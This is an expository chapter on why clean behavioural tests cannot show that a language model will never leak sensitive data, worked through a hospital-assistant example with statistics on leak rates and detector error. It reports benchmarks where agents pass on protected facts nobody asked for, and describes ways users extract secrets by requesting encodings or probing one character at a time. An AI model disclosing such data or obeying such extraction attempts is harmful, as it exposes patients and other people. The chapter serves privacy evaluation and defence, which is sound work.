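# Limits of behavioural testing as evidence that a language model will not reveal sensitive data

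## What behavioural tests observe and what "never" would claim

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Organisations that connect such a model to their own records want to know, before they give users access, whether it will reveal sensitive data, meaning information that a given recipient has no right to receive, such as another patient's record or a password. They usually check with a behavioural test, in which a tester gives the model inputs and judges its outputs without looking inside it. An output is a disclosure, or leak, if such a recipient learns sensitive data from it, even if it doesn't quote the data word for word. A test that finds no leak is useful, but no number of such tests shows that the model will never leak.

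Suppose a hospital runs a language-model assistant that looks up patient records to answer questions from staff and patients about appointments, medication and test results. Before launch, the developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no leaks. After launch, the assistant handles one million conversations a month. How much should the hospital conclude from the 10,000 test conversations?

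### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers.

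Suppose a user asks the hospital assistant for a neighbour's blood results, and on average it refuses 999 times in 1,000 and reveals the results once. The prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer contains the unwanted output, is 0.001. A tester who tries the prompt once will almost certainly see a refusal and record a pass.

Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the routine always takes the most likely token, which in theory makes every answer repeatable, but in practice answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch alters the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the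 routine picks.

The variation is large enough to affect safety tests. *The Instability of Safety* (December 2025) examined whether models refuse or comply when they receive the same harmful request repeatedly. On average, the decision flipped between samples for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt, which may be enough to sort benchmark prompts into mostly safe and mostly unsafe, but three samples are far too few to detect an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

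### What testers do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish behavioural assessments, which treat the system as a black box, from internal ones, which try to identify the processes that determine its behaviour. They judge that practically all useful assessments at present are behavioural. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, accepts that results on a finite test set do not establish what mechanism produced the behaviour, but still considers behavioural methods essential for quick checks during development and for screening when internal analysis would take too many resources.

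The simplest behavioural test is a fixed question set. The tester runs a list of prompts through the model and scores the replies. The hospital's developer might write 500 requests for other people's records. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and adapt each attempt to the model's last reply. Automated probing uses a program, often another language model, to generate and try such attempts in bulk.

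The weakness of a fixed list of prompts is that users will phrase things in their own way. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that generates variations on benchmark prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 refused one benchmark prompt that asked for racial slurs, so a test of that prompt alone would have recorded the expected behaviour. However, the model did not refuse all the related prompts that the tool generated.

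Red-teaming is more adaptive, but its trials are harder to count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the reply to the last, has run only one trial. A second trial requires a different operator to start from scratch.

### Where the data can sit

Sensitive data can reach a model's output from three places.

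The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they can hold memorised passages of the training text. If the hospital had trained its assistant on old case notes, the weights might contain fragments of those notes that anyone could retrieve with the right prompt.

The context is the text the model receives for one conversation: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents the system has retrieved, and any tool results. If a nurse pastes a patient's record into the chat, that record is part of the context.

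The model can also query systems through tools. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in systems of this kind, lists databases, document collections, external services and stored memories of past interactions. Their contents enter the context only when the model sends a query. For the hospital assistant, nearly all the sensitive data are in the records database.

A test can miss one of these places. If the developer tests the assistant with the database disconnected, or filled with a few dummy patients, a clean result is weak evidence of what happens when the model can call up real ones. Privacy research has also been uneven. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. Less than 8% dealt with leaks through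 agents (models that act through tools) or with the inference and gathering of personal details. *Agents That Know Too Much* found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy, which is roughly what the hospital would want.

### Three claims

After its 10,000 clean conversations the developer might say any of the following:

- No leak was found.
- The leak rate is below p for this prompt distribution, with this confidence.
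- The model will never leak.

"No leak was found" describes 10,000 past conversations. The claim is true if the detector (the rule, program or person that decides whether an output is a leak) worked properly, but it is not a prediction about future conversations.

The claim about the leak rate is a prediction. The prompt distribution describes how likely each input is, and the leak rate is the probability that a conversation drawn from that distribution contains a leak. Statisticians can calculate what value of p a clean run supports, and at what confidence. But the claim holds only for the stated distribution, and it allows leaks. At a rate of one in 100,000, the hospital assistant would leak about ten times a month.

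The claim "the model will never leak" covers every input anyone could type, every answer that sampling could produce, and every state of the records database for as long as the assistant is in use. No number of passed tests can prove it, because the next conversation could still contain a leak, and a single leak would refute the claim.

Dijkstra (1970) described this asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he wrote that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He had in mind hardware at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. As long as engineers treated the multiplier as a black box, they could only test a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's *Structured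 programming*, a working document of August 1969, makes the same remark about programs and concludes that a proof of correctness has to come from the program text.

Dijkstra's remark is slightly too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if the set of inputs is finite, and that Dijkstra knew this. This exception hardly helps with a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible prompts of just twenty tokens, and real conversations run to thousands. A working multiplier that gets a product right once will also get it right again, whereas a language model that samples its output can answer the same prompt differently each time. One answer that reveals nothing sensitive therefore does not show that the same prompt will never produce sensitive data.

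### How much a pass is worth

Passes are still evidence, though their strength varies. A standard measure of that strength is the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of a pass if the model is safe divided by the probability of the same pass if it is unsafe. A ratio of 1 means the pass is equally likely either way, so it supports neither view. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) attributes the principle of measuring evidence this way to the philosopher Ian Hacking. It also gives the statistician Richard Royall's benchmarks, under which a ratio above 8 is fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 is strong evidence.

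In the hospital's case, let the safe model have a leak rate of zero and the unsafe one a leak rate of u. The safe model is certain to pass all 10,000 conversations. The unsafe model passes them all with probability (1 − u)^10,000, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / (1 − u)^10,000.

| Leak rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it passes all 10,000 | Likelihood ratio | Expected leaks per month in use |
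|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | about 22,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1.01 | 1 |

The clean run nearly rules out a model that leaks once in a thousand conversations, but it barely counts against one that leaks ten times a month. By Royall's benchmark, the evidence is strong only against models that leak more often than about once in 2,900 conversations, or some 350 times a month. More tests would lower that threshold, but for any number of tests there is a leak rate low enough to bring the likelihood ratio back close to 1. These figures overstate the strength of the evidence because they assume that test conversations are independent of one another and resemble real ones, and that the detector misses nothing.

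Kaur applies the same measure to published safety benchmarks. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14. If both rates are ten times lower, the factor drops to 1.3. Kaur concludes that benchmarks give good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones, and that one can calculate in advance which case applies.

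Judging a red-team attack by how often it succeeds is a common mistake, as the ratio also shows. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, it is nine times as likely to fail on a safe model as on an unsafe one, so its failure is evidence of safety. If it breaks 90% of both, its failure is no evidence at all, because it is equally likely to fail on safe and unsafe models. To tell these cases apart, testers need a positive control, which is a model they know to be unsafe and on which they can measure how often the campaign succeeds. The hospital's developer could build a version of the assistant designed to leak and see whether the red team catches it. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report this success rate.

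Outside simple cases, likelihood ratios are hard to estimate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a team of six examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument relied heavily on behavioural tests. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh how strongly each result supported the claim. They found the exercise valuable because of the questions it made them ask, but found its outputs "not directly useful". The likelihood ratio is probably most useful as a way to make anyone who cites a passed test say which unsafe model would have failed it.

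### What evaluations can and cannot do

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, reach a related conclusion about capabilities such as hacking. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies dangers from advanced AI. They argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. In principle, evaluations can also assess how far people could misuse an existing model, provided that the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out what it can do. Evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, reliably forecast what future models will do, or robustly assess the risks from a system that acts on its own with goals its developers did not intend, and they do not cover dangers that nobody thought to test for.

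In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws on a benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first score therefore reflected the testers' method as much as the model's ability. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) ask developers who rely on a passed test to state and defend three assumptions: that they considered every route to harm, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and that they drew out the model's full ability.

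Kaur holds that a clean run does give an upper bound on how often a fixed procedure produces harm. This does not quite contradict Barnett and Thiergart, who are asking what any procedure, including one not yet invented, could get out of the model. The hospital has to worry about both. The model's ability to reveal a record is hardly in doubt, since a model with a record in its context can copy it out. The hospital needs to know whether some user can get it to do so. The condition about outperforming attackers is hard to meet here, because the developer's testers had 10,000 conversations and the users will have a hundred times as many every month.

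### The argument in outline

The case against inferring "never" from a clean record can be put in five premises and a conclusion.

1. A model's answers vary by chance, so a prompt that gave a clean answer once may give a leak later.
2. Tests cover only a minute part of the possible inputs.
3. Test conversations may differ from real ones in ways that affect whether the model leaks.
4. Users can search for inputs that cause a leak, and can keep trying.
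5. The sensitive data are within the model's reach, in its weights, its context or the systems it can query.
6. Therefore, passing behavioural tests cannot establish that the model will never leak.

The following sections examine each premise. Chance or limited coverage alone is enough to prevent tests from proving that a model will never leak sensitive data, since either leaves room for a leak that no test has triggered. In practice, the mismatch with real use and the persistence of attackers give reason to expect more leaks after launch than the test results suggest. Monitoring real conversations can catch some of these leaks, but the premises still hold. Developers have the most power to change the premise about reach. If access controls keep a patient's record away from the model altogether, the model cannot copy that record into an answer, regardless of what a user types or how the output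 is sampled.

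## What counts as revealing sensitive data

The detector flagged none of the hospital developer's 10,000 test conversations. If it worked by searching each answer for text from the patient records, the result covers copied text and little else. Before estimating how often the assistant leaks, the developer has to decide what counts as a leak and find a detector that recognises it.

### Forms of disclosure

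Suppose a user asks the assistant about a neighbour whose record reads "HIV positive, diagnosed March 2019". The user has no right to know the diagnosis but could learn it in at least six ways.

| Form | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | "HIV positive, diagnosed March 2019" |
| Paraphrase | "He has had the virus that causes AIDS for some years" |
| Translation or encoding | "Séropositif depuis mars 2019", or the original line spelled backwards |
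| Confirmation | "Yes", in reply to "Does he have HIV?" |
| Inference from hints | "His viral load is undetectable and his next CD4 count is due in June" |
| Composition | One answer gives the time of his appointment, another gives the room, and a third lists the clinics in each room |

A paraphrase states the same fact in different words. A translation or encoding changes the words by a rule, so a recipient who knows the rule can recover the original. Users can ask for the encoding, which makes it easy to evade a search for English text.

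When an assistant confirms a sensitive fact by answering "Yes", the sensitive words appear only in the question, so a detector that checks only the answer will miss the disclosure. A refusal can also confirm a fact. If the assistant answers "No" about people without HIV but declines to comment on people who have it, declining reveals as much as "Yes" would. The safe reply is one that the assistant gives to every such question, whether or not the person has HIV.

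The last two forms differ in how many answers the recipient needs. *Agents That Know Too Much* calls it inference when someone can deduce a fact from a single response, and composition when it takes two or more. The hint in the table works because doctors use those two blood tests to monitor HIV. A detector that judges one answer at a time would classify each of the three answers about the appointment as harmless. If the user collects them in separate conversations, even a perfect count of leaks per conversation would be zero. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) uses an older name for composition, the mosaic effect. Recipients may also already know some of the facts they combine, so *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) measures composition for an adversary with outside knowledge.

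A model can reveal sensitive data by combining details from separate sessions. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tests this with 288 constructed cases in which a user's past sessions jointly reveal something that no single session does. In one illustration, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another, and later comes across a directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The researchers gave the model an ordinary task that did not require the connection and told it not to volunteer private facts. With six different memory systems, the model stated the full connection (person, service, place and date) in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, and in 22.9% when it received the whole history. A case counted only if this happened in at least two of three runs.

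Indirect disclosures can outnumber direct ones. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) gave eleven models invented personal profiles, each with a limit on how precisely one detail could appear in the answer. If the person came from San Francisco and the limit was the country, "United States" was acceptable and "California" was a violation. The models broke the limit in about 10% of the cases where they could, although nobody was attacking them. Of these violations, 10.4% contained the private value, 7.4% paraphrased it, and 82.2% left it for the reader to infer. One model, told to say nothing about a person's occupation, wrote that the person designed "individualized education programs", which is what a special-education teacher does.

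Almost any true remark about a patient makes some diagnoses more likely than others, so it is hard to decide which inferences should count as revealing data. Fujita and colleagues counted a value if a reader could derive it from the stated facts. For example, forty-five years of work experience implies a late stage of life. They did not count guesses from typical associations, such as a country of residence from a surname. *PrivacyBench* (2025) uses a much narrower rule, under which a secret leaks only if the model reveals the core details completely and explicitly, so the remark about the CD4 count would not qualify. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) records full and partial disclosures separately, but its main figures cover only the full ones. Leak rates from studies with such different rules are not comparable, and a developer who quotes one should state the rule.

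### Contextual integrity

Whether an answer is a leak also depends on who receives it. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that privacy requires information to flow according to the norms of the setting it belongs to, such as health care or education. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) specifies these norms with five parameters: the subject of the information, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass, such as confidentiality or consent). On this view, sharing even intimate data respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting.

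The assistant may tell the doctor treating a patient "His HIV test came back positive", or tell the patient himself in suitable wording. Telling a neighbour is a breach, and so is telling another doctor at the same hospital who looks up an acquaintance out of curiosity, because doctors may see records only to treat patients. The same words can be a proper answer or a leak, so no detector can tell which from the text alone. For every test conversation, the developer has to specify who the user is, why they are asking, and what the hospital's rules allow.

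Those rules are not always clear. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2007) explains that medical confidentiality exists because people with a stigmatised condition might otherwise not seek care. She also concedes that her approach relies on established practice and is harder to apply in new settings. A hospital that uses an AI assistant is partly a new setting. A ward nurse may clearly see a patient's medication list, but it is less clear whether the assistant may mention it to the daughter who books his appointments.

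*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned the theory into a benchmark of 936 tasks for agents working across eleven applications, including email, documents and calendars. Each task has a contract, hidden from the agent, that lists the facts the agent may use, the protected facts, and the people who must not receive the protected facts. The researchers drew the protected facts from a fixed list of 39 types. They kept a fact only if a language model judged its disclosure inappropriate from three viewpoints (strict, pragmatic and relaxed about privacy), and a model also checked each contract against the text of a privacy law or regulation. The agent is never asked for protected facts and can finish every task without them. In one example, a recruiter asks the agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate. The agent finds a background check while gathering material and passes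 on its contents.

The benchmark covered twelve agents, each made up of a model and the software framework that runs it. On a single run, the share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. Running each task five times raised that share by 4 to 19 percentage points. All twelve agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so the leaks had little to do with a lack of ability.

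These totals overstate leakage in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The differences between kinds of data are probably more informative. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They were better at protecting data that look sensitive in any context than data that are sensitive only because of who will read them. For the hospital, the time and place of an appointment may be the details most likely to leak.

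### The secret-word experiment

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, examined how much a model reveals about a secret it was told to keep, even when its output never states the secret. They gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it, refer to it or hint at it, and then asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. The fifteen words included concrete objects ("violin"), abstract ideas ("patience") and neutral words ("invoice"). No story contained its secret word, so a text search for the word would have found no leaks.

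A model, normally the same one that had written the stories, then acted as the reader. In the identification test, it saw two stories with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reader saw each pair in both orders, because some readers tended to choose whichever story came first. In a harder test, the reader saw one story and had up to 20 guesses at its secret word.

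| Model | Correct story, after "do not reveal" | Correct story, after "avoid all associations" | Word named within 20 guesses, after "do not reveal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
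| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

The stories revealed the secrets through their subject matter. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and the reader named the word on the first guess. Detecting the signal did not require a model to recognise its own habits, since Opus picked the right DeepSeek story 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did.

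Telling the models not to reveal the word helped four of the five in the main analysis. Without that instruction, readers picked the right story 97% to 100% of the time for those four. With it, readers' accuracy fell by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by far more for GPT-5.4. For Opus, readers were right 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

A stronger instruction told the models to avoid any theme, image or word connected with the secret. The reader then did much worse than chance for every model except DeepSeek. The models had written about things far removed from the secret (for "patience", a man who smashes a plate and drives off at ninety miles an hour), so the reader kept picking the other story. With GPT-5.4, the reader was wrong 91% of the time and would have been right 91% of the time by reversing every answer. But someone would have to know to reverse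 the answers, and telling readers to look for conspicuous absences raised their accuracy above 50% only for Opus and Grok. The stronger instruction did protect the word itself, which readers named in 2 of 210 trials across all seven models, down from 45.

Sonnet's stories under this instruction also give an example of composition. Ten or eleven of the fifteen were set in a lighthouse, though their secrets were other words. The story whose secret was "lighthouse" was set in a hospital waiting room. That story alone reveals little about the secret, but anyone who had read the others could work it out from the missing lighthouse.

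Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no detectable leak, while one with 70 billion reached 84% on the identification test. These models came from different releases, so size was not the only difference. The Gemma 3 family shows the same pattern within one release, with 59% at 4 billion weights and 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep track of their instructions better over a long text and write more varied stories, which gives the secret more choices to influence.

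Short jokes revealed nothing. Scores stayed between 46% and 55%, largely because the models told stock jokes; Opus told the same one for eleven of the fifteen words. Jokes with three or four paragraphs of set-up did leak information for several models, and Sonnet's score was 72%. For the hospital, this suggests that an appointment reminder in fixed wording is less likely to contain traces of a diagnosis than a freely written letter.

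The experiment used models as readers and single words in fiction as secrets, so its percentages do not carry over to patient records. Choosing between two stories is also much easier than naming a word without being given options, but for diagnoses the easier task is often the realistic one. An insurer who wants to know whether an applicant has a particular illness only has to choose between two possibilities.

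### How detectors err

Exact matching, the simplest detector, searches the output for the sensitive text. In the study by Fujita and colleagues, exact matching missed between 81.5% and 84.7% of violations, depending on which model supplied the reference labels. A looser search, which counted a match when more than half of the sensitive text's tokens appeared in the right order, still missed between 54% and 60%.

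Exact matching also raises false alarms. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model on 378,000 real clinical notes and looked for passages it reproduced. When they prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth and appointment details, 36% of the matching text was template wording, such as a standard line saying the patient has no chest pain. That text came from the patient's notes but revealed nothing about the patient.

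Developers often use a second language model as a judge to catch leaks by meaning. These judges can miss leaks and report false ones. Fujita and colleagues ran two judges on the same outputs, and GPT-4o found violations in 10.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 13.7%, so at least one of them made mistakes. They also compared the judges with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of leaks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Exact matching scored 29.4 out of 100, and the two judges scored 57.1 and 61.5. Even the better judge therefore caught no more than 61.5% of leaks, or was right in no more than 61.5% of its alarms, or both. The human annotators did not always agree, and a theorem covered in "What can be proved about a model's outputs" shows that no program can apply such rules about meaning correctly in every case.

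Developers more often report how frequently a judge agrees with people. The judge in *PrivacyBench* matched a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations, and some of its errors were hints that it flagged although the rule excluded them. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, reports agreement of 83% to 91%. When leaks are rare, a detector can have high agreement and still miss them. If one conversation in a hundred contains a leak, a detector that never flags anything agrees with the human reviewer 99% of the time.

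The effect of missed leaks on a test result is easy to calculate. Let u be the true leak rate and r the fraction of leaks that the detector catches. In N conversations one expects uN leaks, of which the detector flags ruN. Dividing by N gives

measured leak rate = r × u.

If exact matching misses 81.5% of leaks, it catches only 18.5%, and the true leak rate is about 5.4 times the measured one. A test run with no detected leaks is also much weaker evidence that the model is safe. An assistant that leaks once in 1,000 conversations would have a 0.005% chance of passing all 10,000 tests with a perfect detector, but a 16% chance with exact matching. The likelihood ratio in favour of a safe model therefore drops from about 22,000 to about 6.

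False alarms raise the measured rate. If the detector wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless conversations, the measured rate becomes ru + f(1 − u). With a true rate of one in 10,000, a perfect catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the detector would flag about 101 of 10,000 conversations, only one of which would contain a real leak. In a test, someone can read the 101 conversations and discard the false alarms (this is harder in live use, as "Monitoring a model in use" explains). Missed leaks are more serious, because finding them requires reading the conversations that the detector passed.

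The developer can estimate r by planting leaks of all six forms in sample conversations and counting how many the detector finds. This estimate is accurate only if the planted leaks have a similar mix of forms to the real ones. In the profiles study, 87% of violations about race or ethnicity were verbatim, compared with 5% of those about geography, so a text search that did well on race or ethnicity would do badly on geography. Fixing the leaks that a detector finds also changes the mix. If the developer retrains the assistant until exact matching finds nothing, the remaining leaks will be mostly the kinds that exact matching can't detect, and r will have fallen towards zero.

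### Whether only verbatim leaks matter

Searching a model's outputs for copied text is largely enough to detect leaked passwords, because a password works only if every character is correct and a paraphrase is useless. The search must also cover encodings, such as the password spelled backwards, and confirmations, because a user who can ask about one character at a time will eventually learn them all. Short numeric codes are more vulnerable to indirect leaks. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), an adversary recovered a secret four-digit number from harmless-looking outputs of Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of attempts, although two of the eight models tested leaked nothing measurable about numbers longer than four digits.

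A model can reveal a diagnosis without naming it, and the harm is the same because it comes from the fact, not the wording. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore counted a diagnosis as disclosed if the model's text named it or indicated it through symptoms, medicines or a paraphrased history. Given only a patient's name, date of birth and appointment details, the model was right at least 98% of the time when it disclosed an abortion, HIV or bipolar disorder, in test groups where about half the patients had the condition. An employer or relative could learn the diagnosis from such a text without seeing the original note. A hospital can rely on a text search to find leaked login details and record numbers, but for diagnoses it needs a detector based on meaning and an estimate of how many leaks that detector misses.

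## What a run of clean answers shows

A clean run of 10,000 test conversations does not rule out hundreds of leaks a month. This is true even under the generous assumptions that the hospital's developer has a perfect detector and that the test conversations are a fair sample of real use.

### The rule of three

Let p be the leak rate. If the conversations are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances in another, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. To find the highest leak rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set the probability at 5% and solve for p:

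(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the leak rate were above 3/n, the chance of a clean run would be less than 5%, so the developer can report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

For the hospital, the limit is 3 leaks in 10,000 conversations, or 300 a month. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 300.

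| Clean test conversations | Upper limit on the leak rate, at 95% confidence | Leaks per month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 in 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The hospital therefore needs about three million clean, independent tests to put an upper bound of one in a million on the leak rate. That is as many conversations as the assistant handles in three months. At a rate of one in a million, the hospital would still expect one leak a month. To be 95% confident that the chance of any leak in a month is below 5%, it would need about 58 million clean tests, or nearly five years of traffic.

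If the detector catches only a fraction r of leaks, the limit rises to 3/(rn). The exact matching described earlier caught 18.5% of violations, so 10,000 conversations it marks as clean are consistent with up to about 1,600 leaks a month.

If p is the true probability of a leak in each conversation, the probability of at least one leak in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An assistant that leaks once in a million conversations on average has a 1% chance of leaking during the test and a 63% chance of leaking within a month of use.

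*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in safety testing generally. Two thousand runs per model typically produce no failures, but a count of zero does not establish a failure rate, so testers cannot tell which of two models with no observed failures fails less often. Some methods do better than direct sampling, as "Estimating leaks too rare to appear in a test" explains.

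### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses, not the probability that this particular assistant is below the limit. If a company tests 1,000 assistants that each leak, on average, 4 times in 10,000 conversations, about 18 of them will have a clean run by luck, and the statement "the leak rate is below 3 in 10,000" will be false for all 18.

To say how probable it is that this assistant leaks, the developer has to start with a probability from before the test, called a prior, and update it with the result. This is the Bayesian approach. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied it to programs that run for a long time without failing. They began with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. After a failure-free period of length t₀, the probability of getting through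 a further period t without failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same calculation, if the hospital's model has completed 10,000 test conversations without a leak, the probability that it will complete the first month's 1,000,000 conversations without one is 10,000 / 1,010,000, or about 1%.

That figure is so low because of the prior. If every leak rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the rate is below one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is rather unrealistic. A more optimistic hospital might begin with even odds between a leak rate of zero and a rate of one in 100,000. The same clean run would then raise the probability of zero from 50% to 52.5%, and the chance of a leak-free month would also be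 about 52.5%.

Littlewood and Strigini give an example of how heavily a conclusion drawn from testing can depend on the prior. Suppose a program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and engineers have tested it for 1,000 hours without a failure. In one of their calculations, an observer who believes after the test that the program meets this requirement must already have given it a 46% chance of running that long before the test began. They add that the Bayesian and conventional approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer has strong prior beliefs.

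The hospital can also use a stated prior to work out how much evidence it needs. Kaur derives the required likelihood ratio from the prior odds and the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. If the hospital starts from even odds and considers launching an unsafe assistant 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, it needs a ratio of 100. It would take about 92,000 clean tests to favour a leak rate of one in 20,000 over one in 10,000 by that ratio.

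### When tests are not independent

The formula (1 − p)^n applies only if the test conversations are independent. But developers who need 10,000 conversations usually write a few hundred templates and vary the names, dates and wording. An assistant that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next version too, so the second refusal adds little information.

Suppose the developer made the 10,000 conversations from 400 templates, with 25 versions of each. If all versions of a template always had the same outcome, the 10,000 conversations would count as only 400 tests. The limit would be 3/400, or 7,500 leaks a month instead of 300.

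Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure the similarity within a group of related tests by the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if versions of one template are no more alike than any other conversations and 1 if they always agree. With m versions per template, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size. With 25 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 10,000 conversations are then worth about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1,000 leaks a month.

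Kaur warns that this substitution is a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average rather than the chance of seeing no failures. A fuller model, the beta-binomial, gives each template its own leak rate and, for the same correlation, puts the hospital's limit at about 600 leaks a month. Under both methods, clustering weakens a clean result, but their estimates of how much differ here by a factor of 1.7.

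Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.26, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each underlying rule supplied about 45 questions on average, and the correlation was about 0.9, so the whole benchmark was worth roughly 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. In a study covered in "Whether tests resemble real use", 896 test pairs were worth about 60 independent ones.

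Clustering adds more uncertainty to a clean run than to an ordinary average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a confidence interval's width normally grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 widens it by about 22%. Under the rough method above, the limit after a clean run grows in proportion to the design effect itself, so the same clustering raises it by 50%.

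The developer also cannot estimate ρ from a clean run, because every test had the same outcome. One option is to estimate it from the version of the assistant that the developer built to leak, by counting how often different wordings of one request succeed or fail together. But the correlation in the real assistant could be different.

Sampling several answers to the same prompt raises a similar problem, which Kaur illustrates with the published report on Anthropic's Claude 2. Testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 answers, and the report says that four prompts led to an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, the model went wrong in about half of the samples. The report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is what matters to users.

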